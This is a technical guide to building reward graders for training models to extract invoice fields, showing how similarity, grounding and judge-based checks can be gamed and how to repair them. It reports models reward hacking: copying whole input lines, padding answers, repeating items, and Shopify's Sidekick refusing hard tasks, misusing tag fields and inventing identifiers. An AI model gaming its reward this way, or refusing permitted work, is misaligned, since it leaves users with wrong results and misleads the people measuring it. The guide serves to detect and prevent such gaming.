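A customer who has gold values can still write a check that wrong outputs pass. OpenAI's string checks include `eq`, which requires the output to equal the reference, and `like`, which gives 1 if the output contains the reference (`ilike` does the same but ignores case). A customer might choose `like` so that "Acme Corp." matches "Acme Corp". But a model that copies the whole invoice line into the vendor field also passes, because the line contains "Acme Corp". The line also contains "2024-03-15" and "USD", so the same copied text passes in all three string fields.

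The tightened schema's 40-character limit on vendors would reject the full 58-character line, but not "Bill from Acme Corp". If the schema accepts any string as a currency, the model doesn't need the invoice, because the fixed string "USD EUR GBP" contains the right code for every bill in those three currencies.

### Similarity scores that reward copying

Instead of a yes-or-no check, a customer can measure how far the words of the output and the reference overlap. Token recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and token precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. The copied line has nine words, two of which match "Acme Corp". Its recall is 2/2, its precision is 2/9, and its F1 is

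2 × (2/9) × 1 / (2/9 + 1) = 4/11 ≈ 0.36

The table compares the copied line with an invented vendor, "Global Supplies Corp". The last four rows are functions from RapidFuzz, a Python library for comparing strings that OpenAI preinstalls for graders. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and are divided by 100 here. The word-based measures ignore punctuation.

| Measure against "Acme Corp" | Copied invoice line | "Global Supplies Corp" |
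|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Output contains the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Token recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Token precision | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Token F1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| `ratio` | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| `partial_ratio` | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| `token_set_ratio` | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| `WRatio` | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Containment, token recall, `partial_ratio` and `token_set_ratio` all give the copied line full marks because they don't penalise extra text. According to RapidFuzz's documentation, `partial_ratio` finds the best match for the shorter string inside the longer one, and `token_set_ratio` returns 100 if the words of one string are a subset of the other's. Both functions treat the output and the reference the same way, so a fragment such as "Corp" for the vendor also gets full marks.

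`WRatio` combines several of these scores. In Debian's *fuzz_impl.hpp*, it multiplies a partial match by 0.9 if one string is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, or by 0.6 if it is at least 8 times as long. When the length ratio is at least 1.5 but less than 8, two strings that share a single word score at least 85.5. This is why an invented company name gets 0.86 for ending in "Corp".

This matters because OpenAI's sample Python grader uses `WRatio`. OpenAI's ready-made `fuzzy_match` metric also uses RapidFuzz, but the guide doesn't specify which function, so the copied line's score could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1. One trial call would show the actual score.

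Copying can be the model's best option even when the correct answer scores higher. If a wrong vendor name scores zero, copying the line scores higher on average than picking out a name when the model's chance of picking the right one is below 90% under `WRatio`, or 36% under token F1. On a full page of 300 words, copying everything gets an F1 of only about 0.01, so the incentive to copy almost disappears.

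Similarity scores are also high for filler in fields with a fixed layout. The placeholder "2024-01-01" gets 0.80 from `ratio` against "2024-03-15", because the two strings share eight of their ten characters in the same order.

Models learn to exploit such rewards. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine, reports that early versions wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. It calls the reward "exact match", but strict equality wouldn't reward longer answers, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. To fix this, it switched to F1. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match, containment and F1 as training rewards for a similar task, and F1 gave the best final results.

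F1 also has loopholes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques that resembled human ones. With a recall-based reward, it wrote far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. F1 worked better at first, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. An invoice grader could have the same problem with line items if it lets several copies of one item match the same gold item.

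### Blanks under a similarity score

RapidFuzz's functions differ on whether two empty strings match. In Debian's *test_fuzz.py*, which contains the library's own tests, `ratio` and `partial_ratio` return 100 for two empty strings, while `WRatio` and `token_set_ratio` return 0. If either value is null (`None` in Python), every function returns 0.

The table shows how a correct blank and an invented number would score on an invoice with no purchase-order number, assuming the dataset records the missing number as an empty string.

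| Check | Model writes "" | Model writes "PO-4471" |
|---|---|---|
| `ratio` | 1 | 0 |
| `WRatio` | 0 | 0 |
| Output contains the reference | 1 | 1 |

When the reference value is an empty string, only `ratio` distinguishes a correct blank from an invented value. `WRatio` scores the correct blank 0, and the containment check accepts any invented value because every string contains the empty string. OpenAI doesn't say whether `like` makes an exception for this case. If the dataset uses null instead, even `ratio` scores both outputs 0. The grader therefore has to handle missing values before it calls a similarity function.

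### Grounding checks and the wrong date

A customer without gold values can compare the output with the invoice itself. The simplest grounding check tests whether the value appears in the document:

```python
def grounded(value, invoice):
    return str(value).lower() in invoice.lower()
```

Unlike a schema check, this check depends on the input, so the correct object for the TechSupplies invoice no longer passes for Acme's. It also catches most plausible filler. But a bill could be slightly longer, such as "Bill from Acme Corp to Birch Ltd, dated 2024-03-15, due 2024-04-14, total $1,250.00 USD".

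| Output | In the text? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor "Global Supplies Ltd" | No | No |
| Vendor "Birch Ltd" | Yes | No, Birch is the customer |
| Vendor "" | Yes, as in any text | No |
| Date "2024-04-14" | Yes | No, this is the due date |
| Amount 250 | Yes, inside "1,250.00" | No |
| Amount 1250 | No, because of the comma | Yes |

Better code can fix the last two rows and the empty string by converting numbers to a common form, matching whole values and rejecting blanks. The two rows with Birch and the due date are harder to fix, because the function receives a value and a document but not the name of the field. It returns the same result for "2024-04-14" whether the model gives it as the invoice date or the due date, so a model could swap the two dates on every invoice and still pass.

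This matters more when the document contains more candidate values. The original Acme line contains only one date, so a check that requires a complete date from the text accepts only the right one. Real invoices often also have a delivery date and a due date, and a subtotal and a tax amount next to the total.

Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained models to find events in a text, such as an attack, along with the people and places involved. The basic reward covered valid format and accuracy against the gold annotations. Adding a grounding reward, given for phrases that appear word for word in the source, raised average F1 over seven datasets from 27.36 to 28.73, although F1 fell on three of them.

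The grounding reward also increased the number of missing event details by 2,422, more than any other reward tested. It averages over the phrases the model writes, so leaving out a doubtful phrase can raise the average. A grounding score for an invoice has the same bias if it skips empty fields.

Adjali and colleagues also tested a reward for how closely a phrase's boundaries match the gold phrase, with an extra penalty for phrases that are too long. This directly addresses the copied-sentence problem, and it raised the score to 28.99, the largest gain from any single addition. None of their tests used grounding without gold values, so the results don't show how far a model would drift if grounding were the only check.

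### Membership checks and the wrong province

A membership check tests whether a value is on a list of real ones, such as currency codes or the company's suppliers. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* includes one for its military press releases. It gives 1 if the output names any of Afghanistan's 34 provinces, and a second function gives 1 if the output matches the gold province.

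The first function gives a model full marks for writing "Kandahar" every time. Like a schema's `enum`, it doesn't compare the value with the document, so the earlier argument about fixed schemas applies to it. On an invoice, it would accept any real supplier as the vendor.

If the gold values are clean, an invented province can't match one. Training therefore doesn't need the list to avoid rewarding provinces that sound plausible but don't exist, which is the reason the post gives for using both functions. The list does add partial credit. If the grader averages the two functions, a real but wrong province earns 0.5 and an invented one earns 0. Some customers may want that distinction, but it gives a guess at any real province half the credit of a correct answer.

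The list is more useful for checking the dataset. The post takes the list's 34 names from outside the gold data because that data contains misspellings and entries such as "southern afghanistan". A check against names from the gold column would have accepted those errors.

Requiring a value to be both on the list and in the document is stricter than either check alone. For Acme's vendor field, it would rule out "Bill from" and most invented companies. It would still accept a delivery firm named on the invoice if that firm is also one of the company's suppliers.

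### Shopify's customer tags

The best-documented commercial case is Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for online merchants. One of its skills turns plain-English requests into filters that select customers. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 talk at a machine-learning conference, describes training with GRPO, using a reward that combined syntax and schema checks with scores from model judges. The grader therefore checked far more than the schema.

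The model found three ways to score well without doing the work:

- It explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.
- It used customer tags as a catch-all in place of the proper field.
- It invented identifiers and used wrong values in fields with a fixed set of options.

Asked for customers with the status "enabled", it learned to write this filter:

```
customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'
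```

The correct filter was:

```
customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'
```

The wrong filter would pass every weak check described so far. Its syntax is valid, `customer_tags` is a real field, and the word "enabled" comes from the request. The only error is that the value is in the wrong field, so a shop owner who ran it would probably get an empty or incomplete list with no error message.

Shopify doesn't explain how the team discovered the behaviour, but says they fixed it by updating both the syntax validators and the model judges to recognise these failures. Afterwards, syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to about 99%, and the judges' average correlation score rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The overall quality of conversations matched that of the version trained with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method.

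Shopify had measured how well these judges agreed with human experts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Rewriting the prompts raised the judges' kappa from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 among the humans themselves.

In a later post, Shopify describes nearly the opposite failure in the same skill. Shopify doesn't store occupations, but when asked to find customers who are doctors, the model wrote a valid filter that matched nobody. Shop owners concluded they had no such customers. The training data came from tens of thousands of successful requests and contained no refusals, and the training metrics didn't reveal the problem. Shopify then added examples of correct refusals, with labels that four model judges had to agree on. These examples helped raise the skill's evaluation score from 0.619 to 0.798.

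### Model graders that see only the output

Unlike string comparison, a model grader can read a value in context. But if its prompt contains only the output, it can judge only whether the values are plausible. "Global Supplies Ltd", "2024-01-01", 1250 and "USD" make a believable invoice. The grader might prefer that invoice to the correct one, which contains "Acme Corp", a stock name for fictional companies.

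Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this limit by changing only what a judge could see. Three judges decided whether documents supported each of 1,100 claims, which people had also checked. Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

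The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the invoice in the prompt and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the invoice it scored much lower than the weakest judge did with it. Adding the invoice to the prompt therefore helped more than paying for a stronger judge.

Acting on a judge's feedback can make the output worse if the judge lacks information it needs. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%, while simply telling them to revise raised it to 87%. The test involved revision rather than training, and hiding the whole task from a judge is harsher than hiding an invoice. But training also acts on a judge's mistakes, because it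 reinforces the wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

### Adding the invoice and the gold value

For questions with one correct answer, Kumar and colleagues also compared the source text with a reference answer. The judge always received the question and the answer under review.

| Also shown to the judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 |
| The source text | 0.852 |
| The reference answer | 0.919 |
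| Both | About 0.90 |

The reference has an advantage partly because a correct answer simply repeats it. A fairer comparison looks only at wrong answers, of which the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the source.

References don't help with every task. When the judge checked news summaries, giving it a correct reference summary along with the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. An article can have many correct summaries, and the judge flagged accurate sentences that weren't in the reference. An invoice's vendor, date, amount and currency each have one right answer, so the gold value should help the judge check them. A free-text description of the purchase is more like a summary, so a gold value may help less.

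A judge can be unreliable even when it sees the source document. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a grading model received the document and the extracted values, but no gold values, and corrected any values it judged wrong. This raised the share of values matching the gold data from 73.3% to 80.5%, but about one value in five was still wrong.

Judges also make systematic mistakes. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) evaluated bibliographic records field by field. Ordinary code settled 94.1% of the fields by exact or normalised matching, and a model judged others. On a sample of 521 judged fields, the model agreed with a human 80.4% of the time. Many disagreements involved the publication type or digital identifier, which differ between a preprint and the published article. A model in training can learn to exploit an error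 that recurs in one field more easily than a random one.

Copied text can also pass when a grader gives credit for partial matches. *From archive to resource* (2026) gives its judge the extracted value, the gold value and a description of the field, then counts values the judge labels "Partially Correct" as full successes. OpenAI's sample prompt for a model grader gives 0.5 to an answer that is "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference. A vendor field containing the whole invoice line could plausibly earn credit under either rule.

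A judge may not follow the gold value even when it is in the prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to general-knowledge questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against those references. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Changing the prompt helped little. OpenAI's list of models that customers can use as graders includes GPT-4o but not GPT-5.

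The conflict should be rarer with invoices, because a model won't have learned in training what Acme charged in March 2024. It could still arise when a correct value looks like a mistake, for example when a supplier's real name resembles a misspelling of a famous brand.

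## Which checks on values make a grader meaningful?

A grader that compares values needs a rule for when two values count as the same, and no single rule suits every field. "Acme Corporation" is a reasonable answer where the gold value is "Acme Corp", but 1,251 is a wrong answer where the gold value is 1,250. In ExtractBench, the benchmark that separates omission from fabrication, Ferguson and colleagues attach a comparison rule to each field in the schema. The schema then defines both what the model should extract and how to score it. Here is how some of their rules would work on the Acme invoice:

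| Field | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `vendor` | Same meaning, as judged by a model | "Acme Corporation" passes |
| `date` | Exact match | "2024-03-14" fails |
| `amount` | Within a margin, such as 0.1% | 1,251 passes and 1,260 fails |
| `currency` | Exact match, ignoring case | "usd" passes |

A margin of 0.1% suits a company's annual revenue, which different documents round differently. An invoice amount should match to the cent.

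ExtractBench also has a fuzzy rule for strings with typos. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, and the passing similarity is 0.8. This rule would be a mistake for dates, because "2024-03-16" differs from "2024-03-15" in only one of ten characters, so it scores 0.9 and passes.

All the rules treat a filled field, an explicit null and a missing key as three separate states.

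### Lists of line items

Suppose an invoice lists paper, ink and a desk, and the model leaves out the paper. A grader that compares items by position checks the ink against the paper and the desk against the ink, finds no third item, and scores the output 0 out of 3.

ExtractBench first has a model pair each output item with the gold item it describes. If the output contains two of three gold items and no invented ones, precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. ExtractBench then scores each field within a pair by that field's own rule.

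Calling a model for every sampled output would make training slower and more expensive. *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) instead used ordinary code to match items in the output list to items in the reference list while training a 7-billion-parameter extraction model. The code measures the similarity of every possible pair, ignores pairs below 0.35, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The list's score is twice that total divided by the combined number of items in the two lists.

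One-to-one pairing also removes the reward for repeating an item. If the model writes "ink" three times, only one copy can pair with the gold item. The score is then 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33, assuming unrelated items fall below the 0.35 limit.

### What ExtractBench found and what its labels cost

ExtractBench contains 35 PDF documents with 12,867 human-annotated gold values. The documents are financial filings, credit agreements, research papers, résumés and sports results. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on them.

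On the sports results, 27 of 30 outputs (90%) fit the schema, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The three invalid outputs explain little of this, since only about 14% of the fields passed in the valid ones. But the figure understates how accurate the values were, because the scoring treats a list of athletes as one field, and structural differences inside the nested records can make the whole list fail even when most of its values are right.

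Structure was the main problem on the financial filings. Their schema has 369 fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of the seven documents.

Each filing took about 8 hours to annotate, but a filing contains about 1,300 values, so the annotators spent roughly 22 seconds on each. On the credit agreements, which average 137 pages, they spent about 39 seconds per value. At those rates, labelling all 800 values in the tutorial's 200 invoices would take between five and nine hours, which weakens the argument for graders that need no labels. Labelling would take much longer for a company with hundreds of fields per document, and longer still if two people label each document to catch mistakes. Ferguson and colleagues had three annotators and don't report how often they agreed.

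### A repaired grader for the invoice

With gold values in the dataset, a customer can replace the schema-only grader in a few steps. The first is a gate on structure:

```
out = parse the output as JSON; if that fails, return 0
if out is not an object with exactly the four keys, return 0
if any value is not a string, a number or null, return 0
```

This gate is looser than the tutorial's schema. It accepts null, because some invoices have no date, and it accepts an amount written as a string, because the next step can convert it. The program that uses the output has to make the same conversion, or the grader will reward objects that the program can't read.

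The second step puts values into a common form:

```
normalise(field, value):
    null, "", "N/A", "unknown"   ->  BLANK
    vendor    ->  lower case, no punctuation, then a table of known aliases
    date      ->  a calendar date, from "2024-03-15" or "March 15, 2024"
    amount    ->  whole cents, from 1250, "1250.00" or "$1,250.00"
    currency  ->  upper case
    anything the rules can't read  ->  UNREADABLE
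```

The rules should accept only formats with one possible meaning. "03/04/2024" is March 4 in the United States and April 3 in most of Europe. "1.250,00" is a normal way to write the Acme total in Germany, but code that deletes commas would turn it into 1.25.

The third step compares each field with its gold value and averages the results:

```
score(field):
    got  = normalise(field, out[field])
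    gold = normalise(field, item[field])
    if gold is UNREADABLE:  stop and fix the dataset
    if gold is BLANK:       return 1 if got is BLANK, otherwise 0
    if got is BLANK:        return OMISSION
    return 1 if got equals gold, otherwise 0

return the average of score(field) over the four fields
```

Without the check for an unreadable gold value, the grader would wrongly treat an unreadable date in the output as equal to an unreadable date in the dataset, and give the model full marks.

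`OMISSION`, the score for a field wrongly left blank, is 0 here. A customer who prefers blanks to doubtful guesses can raise it using the thresholds worked out earlier. The table compares the repaired grader with the tutorial's.

| Output for the Acme invoice | Tutorial's grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|
| The correct object | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| An empty object, `{}` | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three empty strings and an amount of 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
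| The whole input line as the vendor, other fields correct | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| The whole input line in all three string fields, correct amount | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Invented vendor and date, other fields correct | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Four invented values, all wrong | 1.0 | 0 |
| Correct values, but with the amount as "$1,250.00" | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the earlier GRPO example, the empty form and the correct object both had an advantage of +0.90. The repaired grader gives the four outputs scores of 0 for the prose, 1 for the string amount, 0 for the empty form and 1 for the correct object. The empty form's advantage falls to −1, and both objects with correct values get +1.

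A model can still earn some reward without reading the invoice. If 80% of the invoices are in dollars, always writing "USD" earns only 0.2 on average, compared with 1.0 for reading all four fields.

OpenAI's combined name-and-email grader does a simpler version of this without custom code and extends easily to the invoice. The customer defines one grader per field and sets the formula to `(vendor + date + amount + currency) / 4`. Changing the formula to `amount * (vendor + date + currency) / 3` gives 0 to any object with the wrong amount, which may suit a company that pays invoices automatically. The built-in string checks compare text as written, though, so a correct date in another format would fail.

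### Gates and weighted sums

The repaired grader gives no credit for structure on its own. Many published rewards add the two instead:

reward = *w* × structure + (1 − *w*) × values

Here, structure is 1 for a valid object and 0 for a broken one, and *w* is the weight on structure. An empty form then earns *w*. The table shows the advantage that GRPO would give the empty form in three groups of four outputs.

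| Group | Gate | Sum, *w* = 0.1 | Sum, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two broken, one empty form, one correct | −0.58 | −0.42 | +0.30 |
| Three broken, one empty form | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| One empty form, three correct | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

In the first group, a weighted sum reinforces the empty form whenever *w* is above 1/3. In Hu and Wu's recipe reward, structure makes up about 83% of the maximum, far above that limit.

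The second group shows why a grader might give some credit for structure. Under the gate, all four outputs score 0 and the model learns nothing. Under either sum, the model learns to write valid JSON, but its only valid example is an empty form.

Every output in the third group is valid, so the structural part is the same for all four and cancels out, and the choice of *w* makes no difference. *Mental-R1* (2026), which trained a model for mental health assessment on a sum of format and answer rewards, notes that the weight on its answer reward also stops affecting the update once the model follows the format reliably.

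Adding scores together can also go wrong on a larger scale. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The reward was the sum of answer accuracy and four terms for good behaviour, such as basing answers on retrieved text and making valid tool calls. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

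To fix this, Verma multiplied the behaviour terms by a factor that is close to 0 when the answer is wrong. A comparison run without this factor didn't collapse but performed worse. Verma blames the original decline on the sum. Another chapter uses the same two figures as an example of a model exploiting the accuracy measure itself, so it's hard to say how much the sum contributed.

There is also evidence for simply adding rewards together. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that adding a plain format reward often worked best in mathematics training, and that complicated rules could make training collapse. But its example of a bad rule is a limit of 70 characters after the final answer, which is an argument against fussy format checks, not against making credit depend on correct values. *StructReward* (2026) combines the two approaches for reasoning about images. It gives 0.10 for the right format regardless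 of the answer, but credits good reasoning steps only if the final answer is correct.

#### Getting a weak model through the gate

A gate works best for a model that already produces valid output most of the time. If only 16% of outputs are valid, as with the smallest model in SO-Bench, about half of all groups of four contain no valid output and so provide no training signal. If 80% are valid, fewer than one group in 500 has this problem.

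Supervised fine-tuning is one way to make valid output more common before training with a reward. Godoy's reward is 0 for any output that doesn't parse or lacks a required field, but he used supervised fine-tuning first, which raised the share of valid JSON from 42.7% to 79.9%. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a document parser trained in the same order. After supervised training, the parser's reward is 0 for unparseable or truncated output, and other output gets a graded score for the text, its position on the page and other features.

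Repairing small errors before the gate also helps. In ExtractBench, 31 of the 103 invalid outputs failed because of a trailing comma, which a line or two of code can usually remove. Without that repair, an output with hundreds of correct fields would get no credit because of one comma.

Constrained decoding is a less dependable fix for large schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues turned on the providers' structured-output settings, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, even though models had produced valid output for it 62% of the time without those settings. The invoice schema is far simpler, so it shouldn't have this problem.

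#### Paying for structure only at the start

A customer can also give a small reward for structure early in training and then remove it. For the invoice, the reward could start as 0.1 for structure plus 0.9 times the value score, then switch to the gate alone once about 95% of outputs are valid. If the service doesn't allow the grader to change during a job, the customer can run two jobs in a row, one with each reward.

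*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) suggests that the first phase can be short. On math problems, a model trained only for format improved as fast as one trained for correct answers during the first 15 steps. From then until step 100, the format-only model hardly improved.

The small mathematics experiment described earlier had a much worse result: the model lost most of its accuracy after 20 steps of training on format alone. Together, the two results support including the value score from the first step, so that the model never trains on structure alone.

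A grader should keep its gate, which scores broken output 0, after it stops rewarding structure. When Hu and Wu left out their reward for parsing, valid JSON fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. They used no gate, so an unparseable recipe could still score points for its other features. With a gate, removing the structural reward changes only the score of an empty form, which drops to 0.

### Published rewards that compare values

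Several teams have trained extraction models with rewards that compare values, and their scoring rules have weaknesses that an invoice grader can avoid.

#### Key matching plus length

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. The main reward averages two numbers. The first is the share of all keys in the output or the gold object whose values are equal in both. The second is the length of the shorter object divided by the length of the longer one.

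The length term rewards output of the right length, even if its values are wrong. Suppose the model answers the Acme invoice with "Beta Corp", "2024-01-01", 9800 and "EUR". All four values are wrong, but the object is as long as the correct one, so it scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. If length means characters, an empty form scores about 0.3, so invented values score higher than blanks. If length means the number of keys, both score 0.5.

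The length term may exist because the matching rule is strict. The rule compares only the top level of the JSON, so one wrong value in a nested list makes the whole list count as wrong. Comparing individual values, as ExtractBench does, gives partial credit without rewarding length.

The reward is also rounded to one decimal place. On a form with 30 fields, one more correct value adds only 0.017, so the rounded reward often stays the same.

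On a test of 6,500 documents, the finished model matched 62.4% of fields on average, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek R1. Agarwal and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning after the reinforcement learning, and they don't report separate results for the two stages. The test therefore can't show whether the length term did any harm.

#### Similarity by type

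Godoy's reward averages a similarity score over the fields, with a different measure for each data type. Numbers lose credit in proportion to their relative error. Strings get a score for closeness in meaning, calculated from text embeddings. Dates lose half their credit for every 365 days of error.

The date rule is very lenient. On the Acme invoice, the placeholder "2024-01-01" is 74 days from the correct date and scores 0.87. A due date 30 days after the invoice date scores 0.94. OpenAI recommends smooth scores because they reward small improvements during training, but a date closer to the correct one isn't a more accurate reading of the page. A model that picks the due date instead of the invoice date makes the same mistake whether payment is due in 10 days or 90.

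The correct date still scores highest, so training favours it when everything else is equal. But on a four-field invoice, the gap between the correct date and the placeholder is only about 0.03 of the total score, so a slightly closer wording of the vendor's name could outweigh it. Godoy acknowledges a similar problem with names, since "John Smith" scores high where the document has "John P. Smith".

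During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose from 0.488 to a peak of 0.661 at step 190, then settled at about 0.58 to 0.59, so the peak overstates the improvement. On 1,000 held-out tasks, the average rose from 0.507 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.573 after reinforcement learning.

Most of that gain seems to have come from structure. The share of valid JSON rose from 79.9% to 89.0%, and invalid outputs score 0. Dividing the average reward by the share of valid outputs gives 0.63 before and 0.64 after, so the values in valid outputs were about as good as before. The newly valid outputs may have come from harder documents, which would hide some improvement in the values. Even so, training on a reward based entirely on values appears to have improved mainly structure, much as it did in SO-Bench.

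#### Rewards based on recall

*MedRepBench* (2025) used recall as the reward for extracting test results from medical reports. Each result has five fields, such as its name, value and unit. Training on 800 reports raised average recall by 6% over supervised fine-tuning alone.

Recall doesn't penalise extra items, so a model can raise its score by listing everything that might be a test result. Feng and colleagues note the same limit in their SO-Bench measure, which gives a high score to an output with all the right fields and many invented ones. For the invoice, the gate already forbids extra keys, but a list of line items needs a measure such as F1 that counts invented items as errors.

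### When the gold values are wrong

A grader that compares values is only as accurate as its gold values. In the military press releases used by *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task*, 197 of the 4,822 records spell the Afghan province of Paktia as "paktya". A model that writes "paktia" on one of those records loses credit for a correct answer.

Under GRPO, a wrong gold value does little harm if every output in the group gives the same answer, because they all lose the same credit. It does more harm when the outputs differ. If one of them writes "paktya", training reinforces that spelling on 197 records and penalises it on the others.

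The post's remedy is a table of aliases that converts known variants to one spelling in both the output and the gold value. Fuzzy matching would be easier, but it fails here because Afghanistan also has a province called Paktika. Based on character edits, "paktika" is 0.86 similar to "paktia", while the alternative spelling "paktya" is 0.83 similar, so any threshold that accepts "paktya" would also accept "paktika". Supplier names can be just as close, so an alias table is safer for the vendor field too.

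The alias table handles known variants, but it doesn't catch gold values that aren't provinces, such as "southern afghanistan". The post's membership check catches those by looking for each value on an independent list of provinces.

Checking a value against the list of provinces doesn't require a gold value, so the customer can run this check on the gold column before training. If a record fails, the customer should correct it or have the grader skip that field. The grader still has to compare each output with the gold value, because a real province can be the wrong one. For invoices, the check can use the company's supplier register instead.

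Gold values can also conflict with the schema. In the three sample tasks that Godoy prints, the schema specifies single strings in fields where the gold value is a list. His gate doesn't appear to check types, but a strict schema gate would give the expected answers a score of 0.

### Checks that work without gold values

Some customers can label few or none of their documents. Several checks can still test the values, but each misses a different kind of error.

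| Check | How it works on an invoice | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence | The model gives a quotation for each value, and code looks for it in the invoice | The due date, quoted accurately |
| Totals | The net amount plus tax must equal the total | Net 1,000, tax 0 and total 1,000 on a bill with $250 of tax |
| Checksum | The supplier's bank account number must have valid check digits | The customer's own account number |
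| Second system | Another model extracts the same fields, and the answers must agree | Any mistake that both make |
| Synthetic invoices | Software writes invoices from known values | Misread layouts that the software never produces |

Requiring the model to quote its evidence makes the grounding check stronger, because the words around a value can show what it means. For example, code can reject a date that follows the word "due". The code should look for that word in the invoice itself, since a model could leave the label out of its quote. An agent can still score well on grounding and give wrong answers. At step 1,000, Verma's search agent had a grounding score of about 88%, but only 19.9% of its answers were exactly right.

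Checks on totals and checksums are easy to run and precise, but they cover few fields. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits, and a random wrong number passes the checksum test only about 1% of the time. That test does not check the vendor, date, amount or currency. Checks on totals cover only the amounts, and they can reject a correct reading if the supplier made an arithmetic mistake.

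Checking for agreement with a second system covers every field. Suppose each system gets 95% of values right and half of each one's errors are identical to the other's. They then agree on 95% of values, and about 2.6% of those are wrong. That may be accurate enough to train on, but rewarding agreement also trains the model to repeat the shared mistakes. Feng and colleagues' training data carries a similar risk, because stronger models wrote the answers and no person checked them.

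Synthetic documents provide gold values without annotation. Agarwal and colleagues had a model write a completed JSON object, which served as the gold answer, and then turn it into a document with varied layouts, table styles and irrelevant sentences. VAREX also started with known values, using software to fill government forms with invented data. Having a model write the whole document is riskier than filling a template, because the model may change or omit a value and make the gold answer wrong.

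The other risk is that real documents differ from generated ones. Feng and colleagues trained one model on 35,000 examples with synthetic schemas and another on the same number with real schemas, and the first did much worse on real schemas. Invoices generated from three clean templates would probably produce a similar gap. The software should therefore include cases that cause trouble in practice, such as undated invoices, due dates printed beside invoice dates, and supplier names with quotation marks in them.

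## How can a grader be tested before and during training?

Before paying for training, a customer can find many of these flaws by running the grader on a few outputs written without reading the invoice. If one of them scores well, a model can also earn that score without reading the invoice.

| Test output | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|
| An empty object, `{}` | The grader ignores missing keys or fills in defaults |
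| Null in every field | Blanks earn credit, perhaps because most gold values are blank |
| Type defaults, such as `""` and 0 | The grader checks types but not content |
| The most common gold value of each field | Guessing works without reading |
| The invoice text in every string field | Extra text around the answer costs nothing |
| The gold answer of a different invoice | The score doesn't depend on the invoice |

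The test should also include the correct object as a control. The next table shows how five graders from earlier sections score all seven outputs on the Acme invoice. One grader uses the tutorial's schema, and another uses the tightened version. The containment grader gives a field 1 if the output contains the gold value, and the grounding grader gives it 1 if the output's value appears in the invoice text. Both convert values to text first and average the scores of the four fields. The fifth is the repaired grader. The values used as the most common ones ("Northside Power", "2024-01-31", 49.99 and "USD") are made up for this example, and the different invoice is the one from TechSupplies.

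| Output | Tutorial's schema | Tightened schema | Containment | Grounding | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Empty object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nulls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type defaults | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Most common values | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Copied invoice text, amount 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer to a different invoice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

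The grounding grader produces the worst ranking, because it scores a blank form above the correct object. The blank form's empty strings and 0 (found in "2024") pass, while the correct amount fails because it is written with a comma in the invoice. Only the test with copied text reveals the containment grader's flaw.

### Why the swapped answer is the sharpest test

A tight enough schema rejects every blank and placeholder on the list, but as shown earlier, it still has to accept the TechSupplies answer.

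The test is easy to run on a whole dataset by moving every gold answer down one row:

```python
golds   = [row["gold"] for row in rows]
swapped = golds[-1:] + golds[:-1]

own   = mean(score(g, row) for g, row in zip(golds, rows))
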